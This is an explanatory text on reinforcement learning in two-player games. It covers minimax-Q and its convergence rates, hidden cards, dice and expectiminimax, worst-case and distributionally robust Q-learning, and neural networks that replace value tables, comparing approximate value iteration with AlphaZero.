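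Littman looked back on this work in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019). The idea came from a video game called "sumo", in which a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent. In 1994, Littman could not prove that minimax-Q converges. Littman learned only later that Shapley had proved convergence of value iteration for these games four years before researchers defined the one-player version.

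The retrospective also discusses objections to the experiment, such as that an opponent who avoids parts of the game during training can leave the learner unprepared for them. Littman considers a later method, R-Max, better protected against this. R-Max builds a model of the game and assumes the highest possible payoff wherever it has little data, which leads it to explore unfamiliar states. It plays nearly optimally in all but a limited number of steps, which grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

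Other researchers asked why the learner should stop learning, since a player who keeps adapting might not need a mixed strategy. Littman accepts that continual learning is sometimes appropriate but still considers a fixed policy that is hard to exploit a reasonable goal. The 1994 paper had already pointed out that a devious opponent could teach an adapting learner a bad policy and then exploit it.

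### How fast minimax-Q learns

*Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) bounds the error after a finite number of updates. With a constant step size α, the bound on the expected error shrinks exponentially to a floor proportional to √α. The speed depends on α · d · (1 − γ), where d is the probability of the rarest combination of a state and the two players' moves. As with plain Q-learning, halving the floor requires a step size a quarter as large, which makes the exponential part shrink about four times more slowly.

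The proof assumes that each update uses an independent sample instead of the next move in an ongoing game. Lee writes out the proof for alternating play and states that it extends to simultaneous play with minor changes.

The bound shows what slows learning, but it is too loose to predict how long a real run will take. For a table of 19,000 equally visited entries with γ = 0.9 and payoffs of at most 1, the floor falls below 1 only if α is below about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

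### Separate learners that see only their own payoffs

Two players who can't see each other's moves can't fill in a minimax-Q table. If each uses plain Q-learning instead, their preferred moves may cycle. In the matrix game with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), suppose Max favours row 1. Min learns to prefer column 2, which pays Max 0 instead of 3. Max then switches to row 2 to get 2, Min switches to column 1 to reduce that to 1, and Max returns to row 1 to get 3.

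In a finite turn-taking game, separate learners can settle because the payoffs for the last move are fixed. When both players move at once, the value of every move depends on the other player's current policy. Even if the players' choices average out to the right mixture over many rounds, each player's current policy can still choose one move almost every time, which makes it easy to exploit.

Sayin and colleagues showed that separate learners can settle if they update their state values more slowly than their move values. In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved a much faster rate than earlier work for players who see only the states, their own moves and their own payoffs. Zhang's learning rule differs from plain Q-learning in four main ways:

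- **Gradual changes of policy.** Each player stores a probability for every move and shifts it a little after each payoff, instead of jumping to the move with the highest entry.
- **No vanishing probabilities.** A penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches 0, and a minimum probability keeps every move in use. The rule estimates a move's payoff by dividing by its probability, so a payoff of 1 from a move with probability 0.01 counts as 100. Very small probabilities would make the estimates extremely noisy.
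- **Slow changes of target.** The players hold the state values in their targets fixed until the game has visited every state, then change each by a small, limited amount. A separate running average, which moves faster, estimates where those values should go.
- **A penalty that fades.** The penalty and the minimum probability pull the policies away from the optimum, so both shrink as learning progresses. They shrink more slowly if the value estimates are lagging behind.

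Zhang measures the *gap*, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current policy. With high probability, the gap after t rounds is at most of order 1/t^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Halving the previous best bound for the same conditions took more than 500 times as many rounds. Zhang cites a matching lower bound for games with a single state, which suggests little room for improvement unless the players have more information. Faster rates are possible when they observe each other's moves.

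The theorem requires that play reach every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever policies the players follow. Littman's soccer game does not meet this condition, because if both players always stand still, the position never changes. The guarantee also depends on both players using the rule. Zhang proves that if the opponent uses a different rule but its policy converges, the learner's payoff approaches the best-response value.

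These results are for zero-sum games. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning process that meets a few basic requirements can lead to an equilibrium in every game.

### Hidden cards

A simultaneous game is equivalent to a turn-taking game in which the second player can't see the first player's move. Hidden cards cause a similar problem, but they can stay hidden for many moves.

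Suppose each player puts 1 into a pot, and Max privately receives a high or a low card with equal probability. Max can give up, losing 1, or bet another 1. After a bet, Min can give up, losing 1, or call by matching it. If Min calls, Max wins 2 with the high card and loses 2 with the low one. Max always bets with the high card and must decide how often to bluff with the low one.

The value of calling depends on how often Max bluffs:

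| Max bets with the low card | Share of bets made with the high card | Min's average loss from calling |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 2 |
| One time in three | 75% | 1 |
| Always | 50% | 0 |

Min always loses 1 by giving up, so Min should give up if Max never bluffs and call if Max always does. If Max bluffs one time in three, Max wins an average of 1/3 whichever Min chooses. Min can keep Max's average to at most 1/3 by calling two bets out of three.

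The minimax backup can't compute this value from only what follows the bet, because Min's best reply depends on the probability that Max has the high card, which depends on what Max would have done with the low one. Including the card in the state doesn't solve the problem, because Min could then choose a different reply for each card. Min would give up against the high card and call against the low one, so Max would never bluff, and the calculated value would be 0 instead of 1/3.

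For this kind of backup to work, the state must therefore include the players' beliefs about the hidden cards. Beliefs are probabilities, so they can take infinitely many values, and an ordinary table can't have a row for each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers a different approach, *counterfactual regret minimization*. This method keeps a mixture of moves for each situation that a player can tell apart, and repeatedly shifts the mixture towards the moves that would have done better in earlier rounds.

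## Chance events and worst-case values

The 1/3 that Max wins in the betting game is an average over the deal of the card when Min plays as well as possible. A value like this depends on how we treat the opponent and, separately, on how we treat luck. "Minimax" usually refers to the first choice and "expected payoff" to the second.

Suppose the example game has a third opening move, T, which tosses a fair coin. On heads, play continues as it does after L, and on tails as it does after R. T is then worth the following to Max:

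| | Average luck | Worst luck |
|---|---|---|
| Min plays perfectly | 1.5 | 0 |
| Min plays at random | 4.5 | 4 |

A perfect Min limits Max to 3 on heads and 0 on tails, while Max averages 4 on heads and 5 on tails against a random Min. The minimax value of a game with dice normally means its value against a perfect opponent with average luck.

### Games with dice

The tree of a game with dice has *chance nodes* as well as nodes where a player moves. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard recursion. V(s) is still the largest V(s′) on Max's turn and the smallest on Min's, and at a chance node it is the average of the V(s′), weighted by their probabilities.

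*Expectiminimax* search computes these values. *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) credits it to Donald Michie in 1966.

The value of a game can depend on whether a player moves before or after a chance event. Suppose a player wins 6 for calling a fair coin toss correctly and 0 for calling it wrong. A player who calls before the toss averages 3 with either call, so the game is worth 3. A player who sees the coin first always wins 6, but a Q-table that left the coin out of the state would give both calls a value of 3. In backgammon, players roll before they choose a move, so the state has to include the roll.

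Chance nodes also multiply the work of an exact search. With 21 distinct rolls of two dice and 20 moves per roll, a four-ply search reaches about 31 billion positions, compared with 160,000 without dice.

Pruning still works, but only if the payoffs have known bounds. Lanctot and colleagues adapt an example in which a move has three equally likely outcomes, all payoffs lie between −10 and 10, and Max can already secure 4 elsewhere. The first outcome is worth 2. If the second is worth 0 or less, the average can't exceed (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4, so the program can skip the third.

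A search can also sample a few rolls at each chance node and average the results. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states, but it can still be very large. With 20 moves per state, four plies and payoffs between −1 and 1, their formula gives about 11,000 samples per chance node to keep the error below 0.4 with 95 per cent probability. Far fewer samples worked well in their experiments.

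Ply-by-ply Q-learning estimates the same values as expectiminimax, but it samples chance outcomes one at a time and averages them over many games. Once the entries for Min's replies are correct, the target for T is 3 after heads and 0 after tails. With a step size of 1/n, the tosses heads, tails, tails, heads give T entries of 3, 1.5, 1 and 1.5, and over many games the entry settles at 1.5. This is the expected value of T against a perfect opponent, because each target takes the minimum over Min's replies before the tosses are averaged.

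### Treating chance as an opponent

A move with a high average payoff can still risk a large loss. Suppose move X yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while move Y always yields 5. X has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so it beats Y on average. Y is better in the worst case, because X can yield −20.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion and introduces a version of Q-learning for the worst case. Heger works with costs, which the program minimises. In terms of payoffs, the update is

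Q(s,a) ← min { Q(s,a), r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) }.

The entry keeps the lowest target seen so far, so the update has no step size. The table below compares this entry with an ordinary average over four plays of X. Both start at 100.

| Play of X | Payoff | Average (step size 1/n) | Lowest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | −20 |

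The starting values must be high because entries can fall but never rise, so an entry that starts too low can never be corrected. If Y's entry started at −25, it would stay there, and the program would prefer X at −20. The error would also spread to earlier moves whose targets use that entry. Littman and Szepesvári therefore require every entry to start above its true value. With payoffs of at most 10 and γ = 0.9, any starting value above 100 is safe.

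With these starting values, a program that always picks the highest entry will try both moves, because an untried move still has an entry of 100. It then plays X until it receives the −20, which takes ten plays of X on average, and plays Y from then on.

The method can't account for an outcome that has not yet occurred in play. The chance that the −20 never occurs in 20 plays of X is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the −20 had a probability of one in a thousand, it would take 1,000 plays on average to appear.

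Littman and Szepesvári extend Heger's convergence result to any model in which the value of a state equals the value of one of its moves. This covers turn-taking games, where that move is the best one for Max on Max's turn and the worst one for Max on Min's turn. They also describe a model-based version, which needs to learn which next states are possible but not their probabilities.

Heger's update can learn the minimax values of a game without dice even if the program updates only on its own turns. Between those turns, only Min's replies vary, so the worst outcome of a move is the one that follows Min's best reply. Against a Min who replies at random, the entries for L and R fall to 3 and 0, whereas plain Q-learning gives 4 and 5. Min still has to try every reply during training. In a game with dice, the update treats bad rolls and Min's good replies alike, so the values it learns are the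 worst case over both.

**With worst-case values, each player needs a separate table.** With average luck, T is worth 1.5 to Max and −1.5 to Min. With the worst luck for each player, T is worth 0 to Max and −3 to Min, whose worst outcome is heads. These worst-case values don't add up to 0, so the negamax rule of changing the sign fails.

### An adversary with a limited budget

Between these extremes, a program can assume that an adversary picks the least favourable probabilities within a limited distance of those the program has observed. Chen and colleagues say this *distributionally robust* learning aims to find a policy that stays effective when the model of the environment is uncertain. For example, a program might train in a simulator and then act in a real environment that differs slightly from it.

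Suppose the adversary may move 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another. It raises the chance of −20 from 0.1 to 0.2, and X falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The effect on Y depends on whether the adversary can introduce outcomes that a move never has:

| Treatment of chance | X | Y | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 5 | X |
| Shift of 0.1 among the move's own outcomes | 4 | 5 | Y |
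| Shift of 0.1 to any outcome in the game | 4 | 2.5 | X |
| Worst of the move's own outcomes | −20 | 5 | Y |

In the third row, the adversary gives Y a 0.1 chance of a −20 payoff, which lowers Y's expected value to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. X remains the better move in that row until the permitted shift reaches 0.4. In the second row's version, Y becomes better once the shift exceeds 1/15, or about 0.067.

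A robust Q-learning program can sample only from the real game, but its target is an average under the adversary's probabilities. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by changing some of the samples. Their adversary may move a total probability of σ to any state, and it does best by moving that probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state in the whole table. The program imitates this by replacing the observed next state with that least valuable state whenever the observed state is among the most valuable σ of outcomes.

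For X with σ = 0.1, the top outcome has probability 0.9, so the program replaces it with −20 one time in nine. This raises the share of −20 in the targets from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9/9 = 0.2, and the targets average 4.

The program has to estimate where the top σ begins for each move, and that boundary shifts as the table changes. Jiao and Li divide training into stages. In each stage, the program computes targets from the state values it had two stages earlier, which stay fixed, and the boundaries it estimated for those values in the previous stage. It also estimates boundaries for the values it will use in the next stage. This requires only a few extra numbers per table entry.

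**How many moves it takes.** In the version of October 2026, Jiao and Li prove that, with high probability, every entry is within ε of its robust value after a number of moves whose main term is of order

1 / ( μ ε² (1−γ)³ · max(1−γ, σ) ),

where μ is again the share of moves that go to the least-visited entry. The formula omits logarithmic factors, and the start-up term is the same as for ordinary Q-learning.

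If σ is below 1−γ, the main term also matches that of ordinary Q-learning. For larger σ, it is smaller. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, for example, it is a tenth as large. The term shrinks because the adversary can send every move to the worst state with probability σ. This limits how much more any state can be worth than the worst one, and a smaller range of values leaves less noise to average out. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the best and worst states is at most 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)), which is about 9 in this example, compared with up to 100 without the adversary.

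The theorem has several conditions:

- There is one decision-maker, γ is at least 1/2, and the rewards are known numbers between 0 and 1.
- The data come from one continuous run under a fixed policy that keeps trying every move and whose starting position loses its influence at a steady rate.
- The adversary has the same budget σ for every move in every state and can spend all of it each time.
- The step sizes and stages depend on μ and on the total number of moves, so the program needs both in advance.

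The theorem therefore doesn't cover a learner that faces both a limited adversary and an opponent, but the exact robust backup extends to turn-taking games. Taking the lowest average over a fixed set of probabilities is a non-expansion, so the equations still have exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) measures the adversary's changes by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the adversary changes an outcome's probability from p to q, that outcome contributes q · log(q/p), and the divergence is the sum over all outcomes. Making an impossible outcome possible would make the divergence infinite, so Y stays at 5 under any finite limit on the divergence. Lowering X to 4 requires a divergence of about 0.044, and making the −20 certain requires log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

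In general, once the budget reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the game, the problem becomes Heger's worst case. The number of samples needed is then proportional to the number of table entries divided by p. It doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because the learner only has to find out which outcomes are possible. With a very small budget, learning takes about as many samples as the best methods need without an adversary. Wang and colleagues prove that it can take substantially more samples when the budget is between these extremes. Their results assume that the learner can request samples of any move in any state.

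### Choosing between the criteria

The case for averages is strongest when a player faces the same gamble many times and can absorb the losses. Over 100 plays, X earns 700 on average and Y earns 500, and X earns less than Y only if the −20 comes up at least 17 times, which has a probability of about 2 per cent. Averages also suit most games with fair dice, where the probabilities are known and the payoffs only record who won, so the expected payoff measures the chance of winning.

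The main objection is that a rare disaster barely changes an average. If X had a one in a thousand chance of losing 1,000 instead of its one in ten chance of losing 20, its expected payoff would be almost 9. A player who would be ruined by that loss might still prefer Y, because the gains from later plays would come too late.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives clinical treatment planning as a setting where the worst outcome can matter most. A worst-case value is also a guarantee that holds for any probabilities, as long as the list of possible outcomes is complete.

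A worst-case player ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, and may find that every move looks equally bad. In the dice game Pig, which Lanctot and colleagues used in their tests, two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls two dice repeatedly and can stop at any time to keep the turn's total. A roll with a 1 ends the turn and scores nothing. In the worst case, Max always rolls a 1 and Min never does. Unless Max can win by stopping at once, both rolling and stopping lead to a loss, so they have the same worst-case value.

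Another compromise, also from *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, is to average only the worst share α of outcomes at each step. For X with α = 0.2, half of that share is −20 and half is 10, so X is worth −5. Y is better than X when α is below 0.6. At α = 1, this method gives the ordinary average.

Limited adversaries and partial averages both require someone to choose a number, and the choice can decide which move looks best. Even a weak adversary can have a large effect over a long game. If a plan needs ten moves that always succeed in training, an adversary who can make each one fail with probability 0.1 lowers the plan's chance of success to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Training data can't show whether 0.1 is realistic, because that depends on how far the real environment differs from the training environment.

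## When a neural network replaces the table

All the methods so far store a separate number for every state, or for every move in every state. Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10¹² positions with up to seven moves in each, so a Q-table would need up to 32 trillion entries, or about 127 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A program that updated a million entries per second would take up to a year to update each one once. Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones, has about 10²² positions on a 7×7 board. Visiting each one once at the same speed would take about 300 million years.

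A *neural network* removes the need for a table by computing a value from the position itself. Its input is a list of numbers that describe the board, such as a 1 for every square that holds one of the mover's discs. The network combines these numbers in several layers, using adjustable multipliers called *weights*, and outputs an estimated value. To correct an estimate, the program changes all the weights slightly, in the direction that moves the output towards the target. A network with a million weights has one weight for every 4.5 million positions in Connect Four.

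### One correction changes many positions

All positions share the same weights, so correcting the value of one position also changes the values of others. This lets the program give sensible values to positions it has never seen. However, the convergence proof for tables no longer applies, because it assumes that an update changes only one entry.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A single player in position S has one move, which pays nothing and leads to position T. The only move in T ends the game with a payoff of 0, so both positions are worth 0. The "network" has one weight, w, and gives S the value w and T the value 2w. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the two possible updates are:

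- In S, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The gap is 0.8w, so w rises to 1.08w.
- In T, the target is 0 and the gap is −2w. The weight counts double in T, so w changes by 0.1 × 2 × (−2w) and falls to 0.6w.

If the program updates both positions equally often, w shrinks to 0 and both values become correct. If it updates only S, w grows by 8 per cent each time and is about 100 times as large after 60 updates.

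This growth requires three conditions. The first is approximation. In a table, T would have its own entry, which updates to S would not change. The second is learning from estimates. If the target for S were the final payoff of 0, w would shrink. The third is off-policy data. A program that learned from its own complete games would update T as often as S, since S always leads to T. This combination, which Sutton and Barto call the *deadly triad*, makes divergence possible but not certain.

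### Learning from one-step minimax targets

Boige and colleagues tested a method that has all three ingredients. They call it *approximate value iteration*, because it applies the negamax rule with a network in place of the table of state values. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program makes a fixed copy of the network and plays 128 games in parallel, for 128 moves each.
2. In every position, it tries each legal move and looks up the copy's value for the position that follows. The target is the highest value of any move for the player to move, after the change of sign. A move that ends the game counts with its true result.
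3. It then plays the move with the highest value, or a random move with probability 0.3.
4. It trains the network on random batches from the last million recorded positions, reducing the squared gap between output and target.

A full run had 2.4 million weight updates. At these settings it covered about 150 million positions, or at most one in 30,000 Connect Four positions.

This method is not Q-learning, because the program uses the rules to examine every successor of a position, whereas Q-learning observes only the successor of the move it made. The program uses sampled play only to choose positions. The network also stores one value per position instead of one per move. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about Q-learning with a network. Anderson and colleagues left that combination to future work in their study of the ply-by-ply update.

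For comparison, the researchers trained a version of AlphaZero, a method that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Its network outputs a value for the position and a probability for each move, and Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose moves. The search ran between 32 and 512 simulations per move. AlphaZero trains the value output to match the final result of the game in which the position occurred.

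The researchers ran approximate value iteration 20 times in each game, and none of the 40 runs diverged. They ran AlphaZero five times at each search setting. They compared the learned values with exact values from an oracle on 1,500 Connect Four positions and 445 Hex positions, all from random play. Approximate value iteration had a lower average error in both games, and the gap grew during training. AlphaZero's values improved with more simulations, but its error remained higher even with 512. The paper plots these errors but doesn't list the numbers.

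| | Connect Four | Hex 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| Score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move, value iteration | at most 7 | at most 49 |
| Network evaluations per move, AlphaZero | 512 | 512 |
| Training time, value iteration | about 2 hours | about 20 hours |
| Training time, AlphaZero | 3 hours to 2 days | 20 hours to 4 days |

The scores, shown with 95 per cent confidence intervals, count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Approximate value iteration was therefore slightly weaker in Connect Four. Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.38 means approximate value iteration won about 69 per cent of the games, while looking only one move ahead. The training times are rough because the runs used different machines.

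The difference in targets is a likely reason for AlphaZero's larger value errors. The result of a game depends on every later mistake, so it reflects how the program plays rather than how perfect players would. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) examined Connect Four self-play games by their own AlphaZero program. The player to move was losing against perfect play in 814 positions, but went on to win from 117 of them. The average result across the 814 positions was therefore at least −0.71, although their minimax value was −1. A one-step minimax target isn't affected by the opponent's later mistakes, but it is affected by errors in the network's estimates.

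AlphaZero's search also made fewer errors against the oracle when Boige and colleagues kept its move probabilities but replaced its values with the better ones from approximate value iteration. This held at every number of simulations they tested.

The researchers also trained five networks each for two larger games, Othello and Go on a 9×9 board, with 15 per cent random moves. The networks' opponent was MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program. Training was stable and play improved steadily, but the networks, looking one move ahead, remained weaker than MiniZero in both games. The computation was unequal, since MiniZero ran 200 simulations per move, while looking one move ahead in a typical Othello position means evaluating about 10 legal moves. Putting the new values into MiniZero's search made it stronger in both games, which suggests that the values were useful and the shallow search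 was the main weakness. Without an oracle, these matches can't show how close the values are to the minimax values.

### Whether errors cancel between players

Boige and colleagues suggest that the change of turn may have helped keep training from diverging. With one decision-maker, an overestimate caused by maximisation bias raises the target one move earlier, where taking the maximum again adds to it. In a game, the minus sign turns an overestimate for one player into an underestimate for the other one ply earlier, so the errors may partly cancel.

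Suppose that each backup adds an error of 0.05 and that there is no discount. The total error then depends on whom the errors favour:

| Source of error | 1 ply from the end | 2 plies | 3 plies | 20 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player, values always too high | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Two players, too high for whoever moves | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two players, always too high for Max | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

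The second row is the case the researchers have in mind. The third row could arise if the network overrated a formation that only Max has. Those errors would favour Max at every ply, so the change of turn wouldn't cancel them.

With shared weights, whether w grows also depends on the signs of the values the network gives S and T. Suppose Max moves in S and Min moves in T, and the network still gives them the values w and 2w. The target for S is now −1.8w, so each update to S alone multiplies w by 0.72. But if the network gives T the value −2w, the target is 1.8w and w grows as before. The second case is plausible because a position that is good for the player to move often leads to one that is bad for the next player, and a trained network will reflect this.

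One of the study's results also counts against relying on alternation alone. In artificial game trees with known values, where turns also alternate, Boige and colleagues found that too many weight updates made training less stable, so they cut the number of passes over the data from four to one.

Other explanations are possible. Connect Four ends within 42 moves and 7×7 Hex within 49, and no position can recur, so every position is fairly close to a true result. The targets come from a fixed copy of the network, and 70 per cent of moves follow the program's current policy, which keeps the data fairly close to its own play.

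Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first is to record signed errors instead of absolute ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network's value minus the oracle's should tend to be positive for the player to move at one ply, then smaller or negative at the ply before. The second is to train on artificial trees of the same size and shape in which one player makes all the moves. If errors are much larger, alternating between players matters. If training is just as accurate, the short games or the training procedure are better explanations. Repeating both versions with a method that reduces maximisation bias would show whether that bias causes the errors.

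### Targets from deeper search

A one-step target contains a true payoff only when the game is one move from its end. In all other positions, the target depends entirely on the network's estimates. A search that reaches the end of the game can bring true payoffs into the targets much sooner.

In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Cohen-Solal (2026) uses a form of minimax search that repeatedly extends the most promising line until the game ends. In the example game, suppose the network's values for the positions after L and R are 2 and 6. The search follows R first, finds the payoffs 0 and 10, and lowers R's value to 0 because Min will choose c. It then follows L, finds 3 and 5, and raises L's value to 3, which becomes the value of the opening position.

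The program trains on the values of all the positions the search examined, not just those that occurred in the game. In this case, it learns the correct values of the opening and the positions after both L and R from a single search. A program that trained only on the positions it played through would learn nothing about R if it chose L.

In larger games, the search can't examine every reply, so most of the values depend on the network's estimates. A further rule is to record which positions the search has solved. For example, one move may be a proven draw while the network wrongly gives a winning move a value of −0.2. A search that always follows the highest value would keep returning to the draw. If the draw is marked as solved, the search can examine the other move instead.

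Cohen-Solal also replaces the payoffs of 1 and −1 with richer ones, such as larger payoffs for quicker wins. This changes the minimax values, but they keep their signs if every win still has a positive payoff and every loss a negative one. The complete program, Athénan, consistently beat Expert Iteration, a leading self-play method, and surpassed the previous state of the art in Hex, Othello and Arimaa. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave had earlier found, in *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020), that minimax search with learned values and no learned policy was competitive with methods based on Monte Carlo tree search. These comparisons measure playing strength, so they are weaker evidence about the accuracy of the values than tests against an oracle.

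### Networks for simultaneous moves

Minimax-Q can also use a network, with one output for every pair of moves. Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025) use such a network in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Game*. To speed up learning, they multiply the usual target by a factor c above 1, then add (1 − c) times the current value of the state.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) has a value of 1.5. A factor of 1.2 would change the correct entries to (3.3, −0.3) and (0.9, 2.1). The solution of the game stays the same, since the value is still 1.5 and Max still plays row 1 a quarter of the time.

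Gautam and colleagues tested it on Littman's soccer game and on a game in which a guard tries to intercept an invader, each in versions with 49 and 121 states. In the larger soccer game, the final average squared gap between the network's outputs and its targets was 0.177 with the ordinary target, 0.021 with c = 1.2 and 0.356 with c = 2, so the factor c needs careful tuning. A small gap shows only that the network's outputs are close to its own targets. These games are small enough to solve exactly, so comparing the outputs with the true values would have been a stronger test.

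Their convergence proof covers linear approximation, in which each value is a weighted sum of fixed features, but not the neural networks used in the experiments. It also assumes that the average update brings any two sets of weights closer together. In the example with S and T, updating only S moves the two sets of weights further apart, so the proof doesn't rule out that kind of divergence.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

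A network can support strong play and still give wrong values to many positions. Kong and colleagues compared their AlphaZero program's moves with those of an exact Connect Four solver. The program made mistakes in all 60 self-play games, although 79 per cent of the moves matched the solver's choice. It matched the solver in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. The solver also scores wins by their speed, so some of these mismatches may be moves that win more slowly without changing the result.

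Kong and colleagues' experiment with Chomp gives clearer evidence of a gap between common and unusual positions. Players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with every square below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left square loses. After they added the solver's best moves to the training data on a 10×11 board, the program played 60 games from the opening without a mistake, but it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

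Some games are difficult for networks even when a table would be easy to fill. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple test for who is winning. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column.

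Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on three sizes of Nim and checked whether its network could tell winning positions from losing ones:

| Heaps | Positions | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

Backward induction could fill a table of 645,120 values quickly and exactly. The network does badly because removing a single counter can reverse the result, so similar positions don't have similar values. Zhou and Riis add that hiding even a small part of a Nim position can make it impossible to judge, while part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

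The same study found that a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after searching more than a million positions. Its network had given the winning first move a lower probability than another move, and the search did not correct this. Zhou and Riis note that an ordinary alpha-beta search would usually find such a checkmate almost at once.

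These failures mean that strong play is poor evidence that a network's values equal the minimax values everywhere. A low average error isn't enough either. If a network gives exact values in 99 per cent of positions and scores a win as a loss in the rest, its average error is 0.02, but its largest error is 2. The guarantee for a table depends on the largest error, E, and nobody can measure a network's largest error by sampling a few thousand positions.

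Self-play may also fail to correct such errors. *Search-contempt* (2025) explains that an ordinary tree search tends to avoid certain tricky chess positions that the network badly misjudges, so these positions seldom appear in the training games and the network has little chance to learn their true values. The paper proposes a modified search that steers play toward these positions, even when the best moves don't lead to them, so that the next round of training is more likely to correct the errors.
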